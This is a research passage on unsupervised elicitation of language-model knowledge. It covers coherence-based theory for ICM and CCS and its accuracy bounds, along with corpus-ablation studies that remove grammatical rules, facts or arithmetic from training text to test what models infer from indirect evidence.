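In corpus ablation, everything after pretraining should be identical for the intact, filtered and randomly reduced models: the items and their balance, the consistency rules, the starting labels, the stopping point and the number of golden labels used to set the ceiling. But if the filter deleted every text containing "harmless", a model asked which response is more harmless may fail only because it does not know the word. Researchers should therefore write a second version of the prompt before training, using only words that remain in the filtered corpus, and run both versions on all three models.

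Comparisons between base models have the opposite difficulty. It is easy to give every model the same prompt, but a strong model may understand a format that a weak one can't. Giving every model the same randomly labelled examples reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Each model also needs its own floor and ceiling, and for an untrained network the two may be so close that only the raw accuracies are worth reporting. Choosing the better of two readings afterwards is risky here, because a method that guesses on 1,000 items will then average about 51.3%, and more if researchers also pick the best of many layers. Researchers should make both choices on separate items and keep those choices fixed for the final test.

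For tasks without textual precedent, people have to write the description, the items and the rules from scratch, so supervision can more easily enter unnoticed. If the prompt fully defines the new distinction, it gives the model the concept, but if it gives no hint of the distinction, the model is certain to fail, as ICM was with the poems about the sun. Researchers should therefore use the same description for the floor, the unsupervised method and the golden labels, and publish it word for word. The consistency rules must follow from the form of the items, so that somebody who does not know the answers could apply them.

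## What theory predicts when the pretrained model changes

If human writing supplies the supervision, changing a model's pretraining text should change the labels that a search finds. Pretraining runs are expensive, so it helps to work out beforehand how large the change should be and which results would be surprising. The fullest theory comes from Qiu and colleagues and is based on a quantity they call coherence.

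### Coherence as a probability and as a length

For a complete set of answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to a list of questions, coherence is the joint log-probability:

$$\chi(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}) = \log_2 P(a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

The second equality is the product rule of probability, so the order of the questions makes no difference. Qiu and colleagues give the example of asking which sauce somebody puts on burgers and which on fries. Suppose 30% of people have mayonnaise on both, and four other combinations, such as mustard with ketchup, account for 17.5% each. Mayonnaise on both has a coherence of $\log_2 0.3 = -1.74$, and mustard with ketchup has $-2.51$. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, even though more people put mustard on a burger (35%) than mayonnaise (30%). A search for coherence can select an answer that isn't the most likely one to a single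 question, which is how it could improve on simply asking the model.

Coherence can also be expressed as a description length. A good code uses fewer bits for likelier messages, and a message of probability $P$ needs about $-\log_2 P$ bits. The number of bits needed to encode a set of answers is therefore its coherence with the sign reversed. If a model gives every one of 2,000 labels a probability of 0.5, encoding the set takes 2,000 bits. If it infers the rule from the first few labels and gives each later one a probability of 0.99, the later labels take only about 29 bits in total. Maximising coherence means looking for the labelling with the shortest description, given what the model already contains.

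ICM scores each label given all the others, including later ones, and this can change which set of labels scores highest. The table gives both scores for the original sauce percentages, and again after cutting the "mayonnaise on both" combination to 1% and raising the other four to 24.75% each.

| Answers | Joint probability | Coherence | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise, mayonnaise | 0.30 | −1.74 | 0 |
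| Mustard, ketchup | 0.175 | −2.51 | −2 |
| Mayonnaise, mayonnaise (rare) | 0.01 | −6.64 | 0 |
| Mustard, ketchup (common) | 0.2475 | −2.01 | −2 |

Anyone who has mayonnaise on one has it on the other, so each answer predicts the other perfectly, and the pair scores high on mutual predictability however rare it is. Qiu and colleagues expect the two scores to agree approximately on large sets, because once a prompt contains enough examples, more examples barely change the predictions. They do not prove when the scores will agree, so results about coherence apply to ICM only as far as the approximation holds.

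### The accuracy bound

Suppose somebody does know the correct answers to $N$ questions drawn at random. Qiu and colleagues then choose the set of answers that does best on those $N$ questions after subtracting a penalty, which grows with the set's cost in bits. Let $L$ be the cost of the true answers under the prior and $\delta$ the probability of failure that one is willing to accept. Their Proposition 5.4 guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

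$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2G + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad G = 2L + \log_2 e$$

It rests on an old idea in learning theory. Among many candidate answer sets, some will fit the $N$ known answers by luck. Under the prior, a set with a short description needs less evidence to rule out luck than one with a long description. If the true answers have a short description, another set can only beat them by also having a short description and fitting the known answers well, and such a set is unlikely to do badly on the remaining questions.

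With 10,000 labelled samples, a true answer set that takes 100 bits to encode and a failure probability of 0.01, $G$ is 201.4. The fraction is $(402.9 + 13.3)/10{,}000 = 0.0416$ and its square root is 0.204, so accuracy is at least about 0.80. The next table varies the number of bits for 10,000 yes/no questions. The middle column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model must assign to the true labels, each given the earlier labels.

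| Cost of the true answers, in bits | Average probability per true label | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.80 |
| 600 | 0.959 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.933 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 (uniform prior) | 0.500 | none (−1.00) |

Under a uniform prior, each true label takes one bit to encode, and the formula gives an accuracy of at least −1, which guarantees nothing. The bound can be useless even for a very good model. If a model assigns the true labels 93% probability on average, its guaranteed accuracy is still below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

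ICM's results on GSM8K fall well outside the range where the proposition is useful. If a model is right 77% of the time and gives each of its answers 77% confidence, the true labels take about 0.78 bits each to encode. With one labelled sample per question, the guarantee disappears at roughly a quarter of a bit per label, so the proposition cannot explain why ICM reached 77%. It does show which way accuracy should move when the pretrained model changes, because the guaranteed accuracy rises as the true answers take fewer bits to encode under the prior.

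A more basic difficulty is that $N$ counts labelled examples, and ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues propose using the pretraining corpus in their place.

### How a prior encodes earlier training

Their Theorem 5.8 makes this precise. Let $B$ be the text on which the model has already trained, and $A$ a set of answers to new questions. In the Bayesian case, the theorem reduces to two ways of writing one joint probability:

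$$\log_2 P(A \mid B) + \log_2 P(B) = \log_2 P(A, B) = \log_2 P(A) + \log_2 P(B \mid A)$$

The search varies $A$ and keeps $B$ fixed. Maximising the coherence of $A$ under the pretrained model is therefore equivalent to maximising the right-hand side, which is the probability of $A$ before pretraining plus a measure of how well $A$ would predict the corpus. In that sense, the search fits the training text even though it uses no labels.

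The consequences are easier to see with two rival labellings of the same items, the true one $T$ and a false one $F$:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(T \mid B)}{P(F \mid B)} = \log_2 \frac{P(T)}{P(F)} + \log_2 \frac{P(B \mid T)}{P(B \mid F)}$$

We call the left-hand side the margin. If $T$ and $F$ were equally probable before pretraining, the first term on the right is zero and the corpus supplies the whole margin. A margin of 40 bits means $T$ is about a trillion times more probable than $F$.

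The theorem holds exactly for any system that obeys the product rule, but language models obey it only approximately. Their predictions depend on the order of the examples in a prompt and of the data in fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues call the size of this error an open question. They also conjecture that maximising coherence alone gives the same result as fitting labelled examples with the penalty, provided the number of unlabelled items is roughly proportional to the number of relevant labelled examples in the earlier training. Their heuristic argument for this assumes, without proof, that training loss tracks accuracy and that averages converge as the number of questions grows.

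Qiu and colleagues' main optimality result, Theorem 5.5, proves only that a lower bound on accuracy in the worst cases is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generates the correct answers. Distance here means the average number of extra bits needed to encode the answers with the prior's code. The proof also requires $\log_2(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the failure probability, to be much larger than the number of bits needed to encode the answers. If the answers take 100 bits, a tenfold excess means a failure probability of $2^{-1000}$, whereas the ordinary choice of 0.01 gives only 6.6 bits. (The printed theorem adds an entropy term that the proof subtracts, but the term does not depend on the prior, so the ranking of priors is unchanged.) Qiu and colleagues warn that a method can be optimal by such a bound and still do worse than others on typical problems,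 and they have not compared coherence with other penalties.

The step from this theorem to language models is the weakest one. A pretrained model approximates the distribution of human writing, but the theorem requires the distribution of correct answers. The two are close for school arithmetic and further apart for popular misconceptions. Qiu and colleagues state the condition that the true answers must be more probable under the prior than a typical set of answers drawn from it. Otherwise, the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false. Even this condition seems too weak, because a search for the most probable set can return a false one even when the true answers are more probable than a typical set.

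One of their own experiments shows that coherent answers need not be good ones. The researchers repeatedly resampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, conditioning each new answer on the others. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers drifted into the style of the emotional ones, until an explanation of photosynthesis read like a spiritual meditation. The researchers call the set-up lightly cherry-picked, and they measured style, not correctness. Still, a uniform style is one way to make answers easier to predict from one another.

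Reinforcement learning offers related evidence about what happens when a prior is wrong. Some methods reward a model for giving its own most frequent answer, without checking whether it is correct. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), these methods at first matched training on correct answers, but accuracy then collapsed. Within a single problem, training strengthened whatever answer the model already favoured. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) attributes the collapse to wrong majority answers, because masking them kept training stable. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) concludes that the base model's prior determines whether training succeeds. However, training that reinforced an error on one problem could still correct the answer to a different one. These methods also reward agreement between repeated answers to one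 question, whereas coherence ties different questions together, so the results support the general idea that the outcome depends on the prior more than they support the coherence theory in particular.

### What an untrained model can select

An idealised untrained model gives "true" and "false" a probability of one half each, whatever the prompt contains. Any labelling of $n$ items then has a coherence of

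$$\chi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \tfrac{1}{2} = -n$$

and a mutual predictability of $-n$ as well. For 2,000 items, all $2^{2000}$ labellings tie. Nothing in the score singles out the true one, and a search can only return an arbitrary labelling with an expected accuracy of 50% on a balanced set. The weights of a real untrained network produce probabilities slightly off one half. A search would amplify these deviations, but they have no systematic connection with truth.

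The tie disappears if the researchers fine-tune the network during the search. Coherence then measures the total loss as the network trains on one labelled item after another, and some labellings are easier to learn than others. Even if the network starts from random weights, its loss on the labelling "true if the solution is long" falls during training, while its loss on a random labelling stays high. This applies to the variant of ICM for Claude 4 Sonnet, which relabelled data by fine-tuning. With an untrained network, that variant should find some superficial way to split the items, and if correct solutions happen to be longer, it will score above chance without any help from pretraining.

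### Why consistency cannot do the selecting

One might hope that logic makes up for an uninformative prior. Burns and colleagues built CCS on this hope. For each question $q_i$, let $x_i^+$ be the statement that answers it "yes" and $x_i^-$ the one that answers it "no", and let $p$ be the probability of truth that the method reads off the activations. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\, p(x_i^+) - \big(1 - p(x_i^-)\big) \Big]^2 + \min\big\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\big\}^2$$

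The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Answering 0.5 to everything would also make it zero, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards 0. The motivation was that few features in a language model other than truth have this structure.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by reproducing any yes/no feature of the questions. Let $h(q_i)$ be such a feature, coded as 1 or 0, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. If the probe outputs $p(x_i^+) = h(q_i)$ and $p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i)$, the first term of the loss is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$ and the second is $\min\{h, 1-h\}^2 = 0$. For $n$ questions there are therefore $2^n$ labellings with zero loss, just as there are $2^n$ tied labellings for the idealised untrained model.

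Their second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. A trained probe's answers to any set of questions can be flipped by replacing both outputs on each question with 1 minus their value. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The first term of the loss stays at 0.01. The second falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because it measures how close the outputs are to 0 and not how close they are to 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by taking the minimum over $p(x_i^+)$, $p(x_i^-)$ and 1 minus each, which gives 0.01 before and after. With this correction, any probe can be turned into one that gives arbitrary answers without changing its loss.

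The theorems establish that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. To see what training finds, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to real tasks. They appended either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews and ran several unsupervised methods on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%. Two standard clustering methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values.

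A subtler version described a character called Alice who dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers whenever a text is about a company. Even though Alice gave no opinion on the test item, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer for texts about companies while classifying other topics well. The clustering methods mostly gave the correct answer here, and the manipulation had little effect on an instruction-tuned model.

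The zero-loss labellings therefore differ in how prominent their features are in the activations. CCS agreed with principal component analysis more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, even though principal component analysis ignores consistency. Pretraining shapes the activations, so prominence is a kind of prior, but the added words show that prominence also depends on the items.

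The proofs do not apply directly to ICM, whose main term depends on the probabilities that the model gives to particular labels. But Farquhar and colleagues suspect that later methods will still fail to distinguish truth from consistent human beliefs. A widespread misconception can leave the truth with only a small margin because the misconception also predicts much of the corpus.

### A labelling and its reverse

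A rival labeling that swaps "true" and "false" on every item still divides the items into the same two groups. The corrected CCS loss is identical for both labelings, so choosing the more accurate one, as is customary, adds exactly one bit of supervision.

If a direction separates true from false 90% of the time, using one bit to choose which side counts as true raises the expected accuracy from 50% to 90%, even though one bit is tiny compared with 2,000 labels. A study that makes this choice separately for ten datasets uses up to ten bits.

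Burns and colleagues described a way to tell which group of statements is false without researchers supplying this bit. Their method joins two statements from different groups with "and". The combined statement must be false, so whichever group it lands in is the false one. This works because swapping true and false turns "and" into "or" but leaves negation unchanged. The model must therefore represent the difference between "and" and "or", which it learned from text, so the bit comes from the pretraining corpus instead of the researchers.

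In ICM, the words "true" and "harmless" can distinguish a set of labels from its reverse, and so can some consistency rules. The Alpaca rule, that exactly one of "A is better" and "B is better" holds, cannot, because reversing the labels never breaks it. The GSM8K rule is that two different answers to a problem cannot both be true. Two different wrong answers can both be labeled false, but reversing those labels would make both true and break the rule. On GSM8K, a rule written by people can therefore distinguish the labels from their reverse even if the model hasn't learned what "true" means.

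Mutual predictability may weaken the influence of the label words' meaning. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 when the prompt contains no examples, and after a few examples follows their pattern with 0.99 confidence, whether their labels are all correct or all flipped. Coherence favours the correct version by $\log_2(0.7/0.3)$, or about 1.2 bits, all of which comes from the first label. Mutual predictability is the same for both versions, because it always scores each label with the others in the prompt. ICM's success on Alpaca, where the rule cannot help, suggests that the words' meaning still has some influence even in long prompts.

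### Predictions for the three designs

"The prior supplies the signal" is almost true by definition, since any tendency of the model to favour one labelling counts as part of its prior. It is more useful to test whether the signal comes from human text. It would help to measure how much more coherent the golden labels are than several rivals under each model in the experiment. The rivals could include the reversed labels, labels based on a common misconception, and labels based on a superficial feature. This uses the golden labels only for evaluation.

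Corpus ablation removes some text $B_r$ and keeps the rest, $B_k$. By the product rule, the corpus term splits in two:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(B \mid T)}{P(B \mid F)} = \log_2 \frac{P(B_k \mid T)}{P(B_k \mid F)} + \log_2 \frac{P(B_r \mid B_k, T)}{P(B_r \mid B_k, F)}$$

Removal deletes the last term, which is small if the remaining text already implies the same thing, as indirect evidence does. Suppose the intact margin is 40 bits and the removed text accounts for 25 of them. The truth still leads by 15 bits, so an ideal search still finds it, and accuracy might not change even though most of the signal is gone. Accuracy can drop abruptly once the margin crosses zero. A flat PGR after a single filter is therefore weak evidence against the corpus view. The evidence would be strong if researchers removed more and more of the relevant text, direct and indirect, and neither the margin nor the PGR fell.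 If the margin disappeared and the PGR stayed high, the prior itself would be in doubt, and the consistency rules or the fine-tuning would be the more likely source.

The conjecture about the number of unlabelled items adds a riskier prediction. Ablation should degrade a search over a large set of items more than a search over a small one, because the ablated model has learned from fewer relevant examples. Finding no such interaction would not count against the main view, but it would weaken the theory's explanation of why searches collapse.

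The theory predicts that, across base models, elicitation improves as the margin grows, and that an untrained model labelling from a prompt scores 50%. A correlation between elicitation and model quality is weak evidence on its own, because better pretraining improves nearly everything at once. Qiu and colleagues' own comparison of base, chat and reasoning priors is such a correlation. A sharper test would compare two models that have the same accuracy after training on golden labels but different margins. The model with the larger margin should have the higher PGR, and the opposite result would count against the theory if it recurred across tasks. An untrained model that scored well above 50% would also count against it, provided that the consistency rules were switched off, the orientation was fixed in advance, and no superficial feature tracked the correct labels.

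Tasks without textual precedent are the strongest test of the claim about human verdicts. Some success on them is compatible with the theory, because coherence does not require anyone to have stated the distinction, and a new rule can have a short description if the model can assemble it from familiar parts. The theory rules out success on an arbitrary distinction that the prompt does not identify, such as Wen and colleagues' preference for poems about the sun. The most informative items would allow several equally simple splits, with only one correct and nothing in the wording, the rules or the corpus to favour it. If elicitation reliably found the correct split, its signal could not have come from human judgements in the text.

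## Removing a concept from small training corpora

The hypothetical ablation requires deleting a concept from a corpus, which in practice is the hardest part of the experiment. Linguists and cognitive scientists have the most experience with this. They train small models, mostly with fewer than 600 million parameters, to find out what a learner can infer from limited text. They test whether a model still has a concept after they remove the text about it, which reveals little about whether the concept is salient. They have not tried unsupervised elicitation on these filtered models.

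The steps are the same for any concept. Researchers first define the concept precisely enough that two people would agree on which sentences contain it. They decide whether to delete words, sentences or whole documents, then write a filter and run it over the corpus. For a control, they remove a matched random sample of text from another copy of the corpus. After checking that the filter worked, they train a model on each corpus and give every model the same test.

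### Defining what to remove

The concepts with the sharpest definitions come from grammar. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) studied rules of English that children learn despite hearing almost no examples of them. The poverty of the stimulus argument is that children can do this only because some knowledge of grammar is innate. One of the rules turns statements into yes/no questions, such as "The man who did read the book will leave" into "Will the man who did read the book leave?" The speaker moves "will", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, to the front, even though "did" comes first in the statement. Most questions come from statements with a single auxiliary, so they don't show whether the rule is to move the main auxiliary or the first one.

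Sentences that show a rule at work are direct evidence for it. Indirect evidence is text from which a learner would have to infer the rule, a distinction that *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) takes from research on how children learn language. Yang and colleagues deleted every question with a relative clause attached to its subject, about 0.22% of all sentences. They also studied reflexives such as "herself", which must refer to a noun in the right structural position, not simply the nearest one. For these, they deleted every sentence in which at least two nouns or pronouns precede the reflexive, about 0.067%. Both filters deliberately delete too much, because losing some irrelevant sentences does little harm, while missing a few relevant ones could spoil the experiment.

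Under this definition, the question "Is the boy smiling?" stays in the corpus as indirect evidence. If the researchers had deleted all questions, they would have tested whether a model can learn questions from statements, which is a different and much harder task.

A definition of what to remove can also cover a concept's notation but not the concept itself. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) wanted to test whether a model with no exposure to arithmetic could discover zero. They started from OpenWebText, an open imitation of the web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2. They turned numbers below one million into words, then deleted every document that still contained anything other than ordinary English, such as a plus or an equals sign. This left 45.1% of the documents. Converting the numbers prevented many documents from being deleted, but it also kept "zero" in the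 corpus, along with "nothing", "none left" and stories in which somebody runs out of money. Common date and time formats also stayed. The training data for a model built this way therefore contains very little written arithmetic but a lot of text about quantities.

### Words, sentences or subjects

The best comparison of narrow and broad filters is in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026). They continued pretraining a model trained on English, using about 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Persian, to test whether it could state facts in Persian that it had seen only in English. This required removing 500 facts from the Persian text, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Albert Einstein, place of death, Princeton).

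The narrowest filter deleted sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a fact. A broader one deleted every sentence that mentions the subject. A third replaced those sentences with neutral ones that still contain the subject's name, and a control deleted random sentences. The model chose among five answers based on the probabilities it assigned them, so random guessing would score 20%. The last column covers only the facts that the same model got wrong in English.

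| Persian training text | Tokens removed | Accuracy in Persian | Accuracy on facts missed in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (English model) | – | 26.0 | 24.1 |
| Complete | 0 | 46.6 | 32.1 |
| Without subject and object together | 0.61% | 40.0 | 30.1 |
| Without the subject | 8.50% | 32.4 | 24.4 |
| Subject in neutral sentences only | 8.09% | 28.0 | 19.7 |
| Random sentences removed | 7.79% | 47.2 | 30.1 |

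Training on the complete Persian text raised accuracy by 20.6 points. The narrow filter removed about a third of that gain and the broad filter about two thirds. Oji and colleagues suspect that the narrow filter fails because documents spread facts over several sentences. For example, a biography may name Einstein in one sentence and say in the next that "he" died in Princeton. The narrow filter keeps both sentences because neither contains both names. The broad filter deletes the first, which leaves nothing to connect "he" to Einstein.

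Even a filter for proper names takes a lot of manual work. "Pablo Picasso" is usually just "Picasso" after the first mention, so the filter has to match the surname alone. Stephen Hawking worked in both cosmology and physics, so the list of objects must contain both. Otherwise, sentences linking Hawking to physics would stay in the corpus, and the model could seem to transfer a fact it had read in Persian. Some subjects were too common to remove. Filtering out Iran, China, Russia, Samsung and Microsoft alone would have removed about 6% of all tokens, so the researchers replaced the facts about them with others.

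The version with neutral sentences keeps a name in the corpus but removes what people say about it, so a model trained on it cannot fail merely because it has never seen the name. This model did slightly worse than the one that never saw the name, but 2.9 points better when the researchers rephrased the test as questions and answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether keeping the name helps or hurts.

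With 500 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. If the scores are independent, the fall from 46.6% to 40.0% is barely larger than chance would explain, while the fall to 32.4% is far larger. Each condition had only one model, so the variation between pretraining runs is unknown.

### Matching the amount of text

Random removal left accuracy at 47.2%, so the loss of text cannot explain the fall to 32.4%. In the random removal, Oji and colleagues kept every sentence that mentions one of their subjects or objects. A plain random draw would also have deleted about 8% of the relevant sentences, making the comparison slightly less clear.

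Zeng and colleagues cut the original corpus to the size of the filtered one, which controls for size but not for subject matter. Deleting every page with a symbol presumably removes much of the text about finance, sport and science, so a difference between the two models could come from losing these topics rather than arithmetic.

Yang and colleagues avoided this by starting with the filtered corpus and adding direct evidence back at its natural rate, keeping the number of sentences the same. The two corpora therefore differ in little except the direct evidence. The researchers did this with corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of five, drawn from transcribed speech, subtitles and simple written texts.

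Even so, the filter seems to have affected a rule it did not target. English speakers can say "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?", and the corpus contains no direct evidence for this rule. After filtering, transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, did 9 to 13 points better on it at all three sizes, while LSTMs, an older kind, did worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that deleting other questions gave "wanna" more weight in what remained. That seems unlikely to explain so large a gain, since the filters removed less than 0.3% of sentences. The standard deviation over three runs reached 14 points in one condition, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

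*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) reports that filtering can make a small model lose a rare rule without deleting any examples of it. The model had 11.5 million parameters, and the rule was that a name should override the more common pronoun. The loss depended on how often the competing pattern appeared in the rest of the corpus. A concept can therefore disappear after filtering even if the deleted text did not teach it. Removing text at random does not reveal this problem because it leaves the frequencies of the patterns roughly unchanged.

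### Checking that the concept is gone

Zeng and colleagues checked their filter by measuring perplexity on arithmetic problems before any training on arithmetic. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a model that gives every token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. The model trained on filtered text had much higher perplexity on arithmetic than the one trained on unfiltered text, so it was unfamiliar with the notation. But a model that understood quantities well and had never seen a plus sign would also have high perplexity, so this check doesn't show that filtering removed the concept of quantity.

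The last column of the table above is a more direct check because it covers only facts that a model got wrong in English. The model can hardly have transferred these from English, so any Persian accuracy above the baseline must come from the Persian text or from guesswork. Accuracy on these facts was 30.1% after the narrow filter, almost as high as with the complete text. It was 24.4% after the broad filter and 24.1% for the model without any Persian. There are only about 240 such facts, so each figure has a margin of error of nearly 6 points. But in an easier version of the test, with random wrong answers, the gap was larger, with 39.2% after the narrow filter and 27.0% after the broad one.

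Researchers can also check a filter by reading the text it leaves behind. Yang and colleagues searched their filtered corpus for sentences that might have slipped through and read 1,000 candidates for each rule. They found no leaks for questions and six for reflexives, such as a sentence about people like "her" who get "themselves" murdered. For reflexives, they estimate about 30 leaked sentences out of 1.5 million, or 0.002%, and call this negligible. It is more useful to compare the leaks with the sentences the filter deleted. It deleted about 1,000 sentences, or 0.067% of a corpus this size, so around 3% of the direct evidence survived. For questions, finding no leaks among 1,000 candidates still allows a leak rate of up to about 0.3%. Across all 11,000 candidates, that would be some 33 leaked sentences, compared with roughly 3,300 deleted ones.

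### Zero after removal

To test for the concept of zero, Zeng and colleagues trained their models further on 10,000 sums such as "4+9−8+8=13". Zero appeared in these only as the last digit of answers like 10. They then tested the models on 1,000 sums that involved zero, such as "3−3=0". Over five runs, no model learned to solve these, however well it solved the other sums.

The model pretrained on unfiltered text failed too, so the filter cannot have caused the failure. The researchers also tested two public models with about a billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Pythia, whose pretraining data certainly included zero. They replaced all digits and signs with new symbols so that the models could not recall arithmetic, and both models failed. The concept of zero evidently did not help when nothing connected it to the new symbol, just as a concept does not help in elicitation if the model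 has not learned its name.

A few examples raised accuracy substantially. When 64 of the 10,000 sums involved zero, the model pretrained on filtered text exceeded 60% accuracy, and when 1,024 did, it exceeded 90%. It needed an estimated 48.5% fewer of these examples than a model without any pretraining to reach the same accuracy (95% interval 41% to 56%). Text without written arithmetic therefore still contains something useful for learning arithmetic. Zeng and colleagues don't know what it is, and they leave open whether words like "nothing" play a part.

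This learning curve is close to what an ablation of correctness would need, but there is no comparison with the model pretrained on unfiltered text, so we can't tell how much the deleted arithmetic would have helped. The gradual improvement also looks more like learning a new rule than finding a name for a concept the model already had, and the model without pretraining improved in the same way, only more slowly.

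Zero may also be a poor example of a missing concept. When the researchers held out other digits instead, the middle digits were the easiest, and zero and nine were the hardest. In base-8 arithmetic, zero and seven were the hardest. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from being at the end of the range, where a digit has fewer similar neighbours for the model to interpolate from.

### Grammar after removal

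Yang and colleagues tested grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, where only one sentence is grammatical. A model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing gives 50%. These are the average scores for transformers over three runs, in per cent.

| Corpus size | Questions, evidence removed | Questions, evidence kept | Reflexives, evidence removed | Reflexives, evidence kept |
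|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 55.7 | 55.0 | 52.8 | 53.4 |
| 30 million words | 54.7 | 53.3 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| 50 million words | 53.8 | 54.1 | 65.1 | 62.1 |

Removing the direct evidence made no consistent difference, and the researchers conclude that transformers can learn such rules from indirect evidence. This is convincing for reflexives at 50 million words, but not for questions. Even with the direct evidence, the models scored within six points of chance on questions, which is too low to show whether they could learn the rule without it. GPT-2, trained on far more text, reached about 79% on the same questions.

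Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to 15 grammatical phenomena, using a method they called Filtered Corpus Training. They trained one set of models on about 2.4 million sentences of English Wikipedia, and others on the same text with the direct evidence for one phenomenon removed. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) concludes that language models can generalise from indirect evidence. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy generally fell only modestly. Dai, Zhou and colleagues also rebuilt the filters and found that the share of deleted sentences ranged from under 0.01% to 18.3%. Here too, the models trained on the full text failed on some phenomena, scoring 33%, below chance, on one kind of question.

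However, *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* found only weak generalisation, as Dai and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work. How much a model infers seems to depend on the rule and on what else is in the corpus.

### What the filters left behind

If models learn rules without direct evidence, some of the remaining sentences must be teaching them. Dai and colleagues looked for these sentences with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training sentence had been absent. They took pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and used a loss $f$ that is low when the model clearly prefers the grammatical one:

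$$f = -\ln \sigma\big(\ln P(\text{grammatical}) - \ln P(\text{ungrammatical})\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Removing training sentence $i$ from a corpus of $N$ sentences changes the loss by approximately

$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

The vector $g_i$ is the gradient of the training loss on that sentence, which gives the direction the sentence moves the weights $\theta$. The vector $q$ is the gradient of $f$, and the matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. The product is large if the sentence moves the weights in a direction that matters for the grammatical test. The matrix $H$ is too big to invert exactly, so the researchers approximated the inverse. They also corrected for sentences with unusually large gradients.

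For each phenomenon, the researchers took the 60,000 most influential sentences that the filter would not delete, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model without them. For all 15 phenomena and in all five repetitions, accuracy on new sentence pairs fell further than after removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra fall ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points at the median, so these sentences do not simply help with every phenomenon.

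The filters miss most of the influential text. When the researchers ranked all the sentences in the corpus by influence, direct evidence made up at most 34.1% of the top 60,000 for any phenomenon, with a median of 5.7%. In the five cases with enough direct evidence to remove 60,000 sentences, removing them did less damage than removing the influential indirect sentences. This comparison favours the indirect evidence, because the researchers chose the indirect sentences for their influence but drew the direct ones at random, in one case from nearly 450,000.

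Some of this "indirect" evidence is direct in the ordinary sense. One filter removes sentences in which a word like "this" or "those" agrees with the noun that follows, but only if the noun is on a list of about 450. A sentence containing "those products" stays in because "products" is not on the list. Patil and colleagues designed the filter this way to test whether a model could extend the rule to new nouns, and it suits that purpose, but the result doesn't show that a model learned agreement without seeing any examples of it. Other influential sentences are closer to the usual meaning of indirect evidence. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has a reflexive that agrees with its subject, but lacks the relative clause that would make it a direct example.

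Searching for similar words was a poor way to find the influential sentences. They shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test than random sentences did, and removing the sentences closest in vocabulary hurt accuracy less than removing the influential ones. Similar structure was a better guide. In the 11 phenomena where the comparison was possible, the influential sentences satisfied the structural parts of a filter 1.3 to 62 times as often as random ones.

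Losses were generally largest where the original model was weak, so part of the effect may be the loss of fragile habits rather than real rules. The researchers also did not read a sample of the remaining text to estimate how many direct examples their filters had missed.

### Inference or leakage

When a model still has a concept after filtering, it may have inferred the concept from indirect evidence, or the filter may have missed some direct evidence. These explanations are hard to tell apart from accuracy alone, and a better filter makes the second less likely but can't rule it out.

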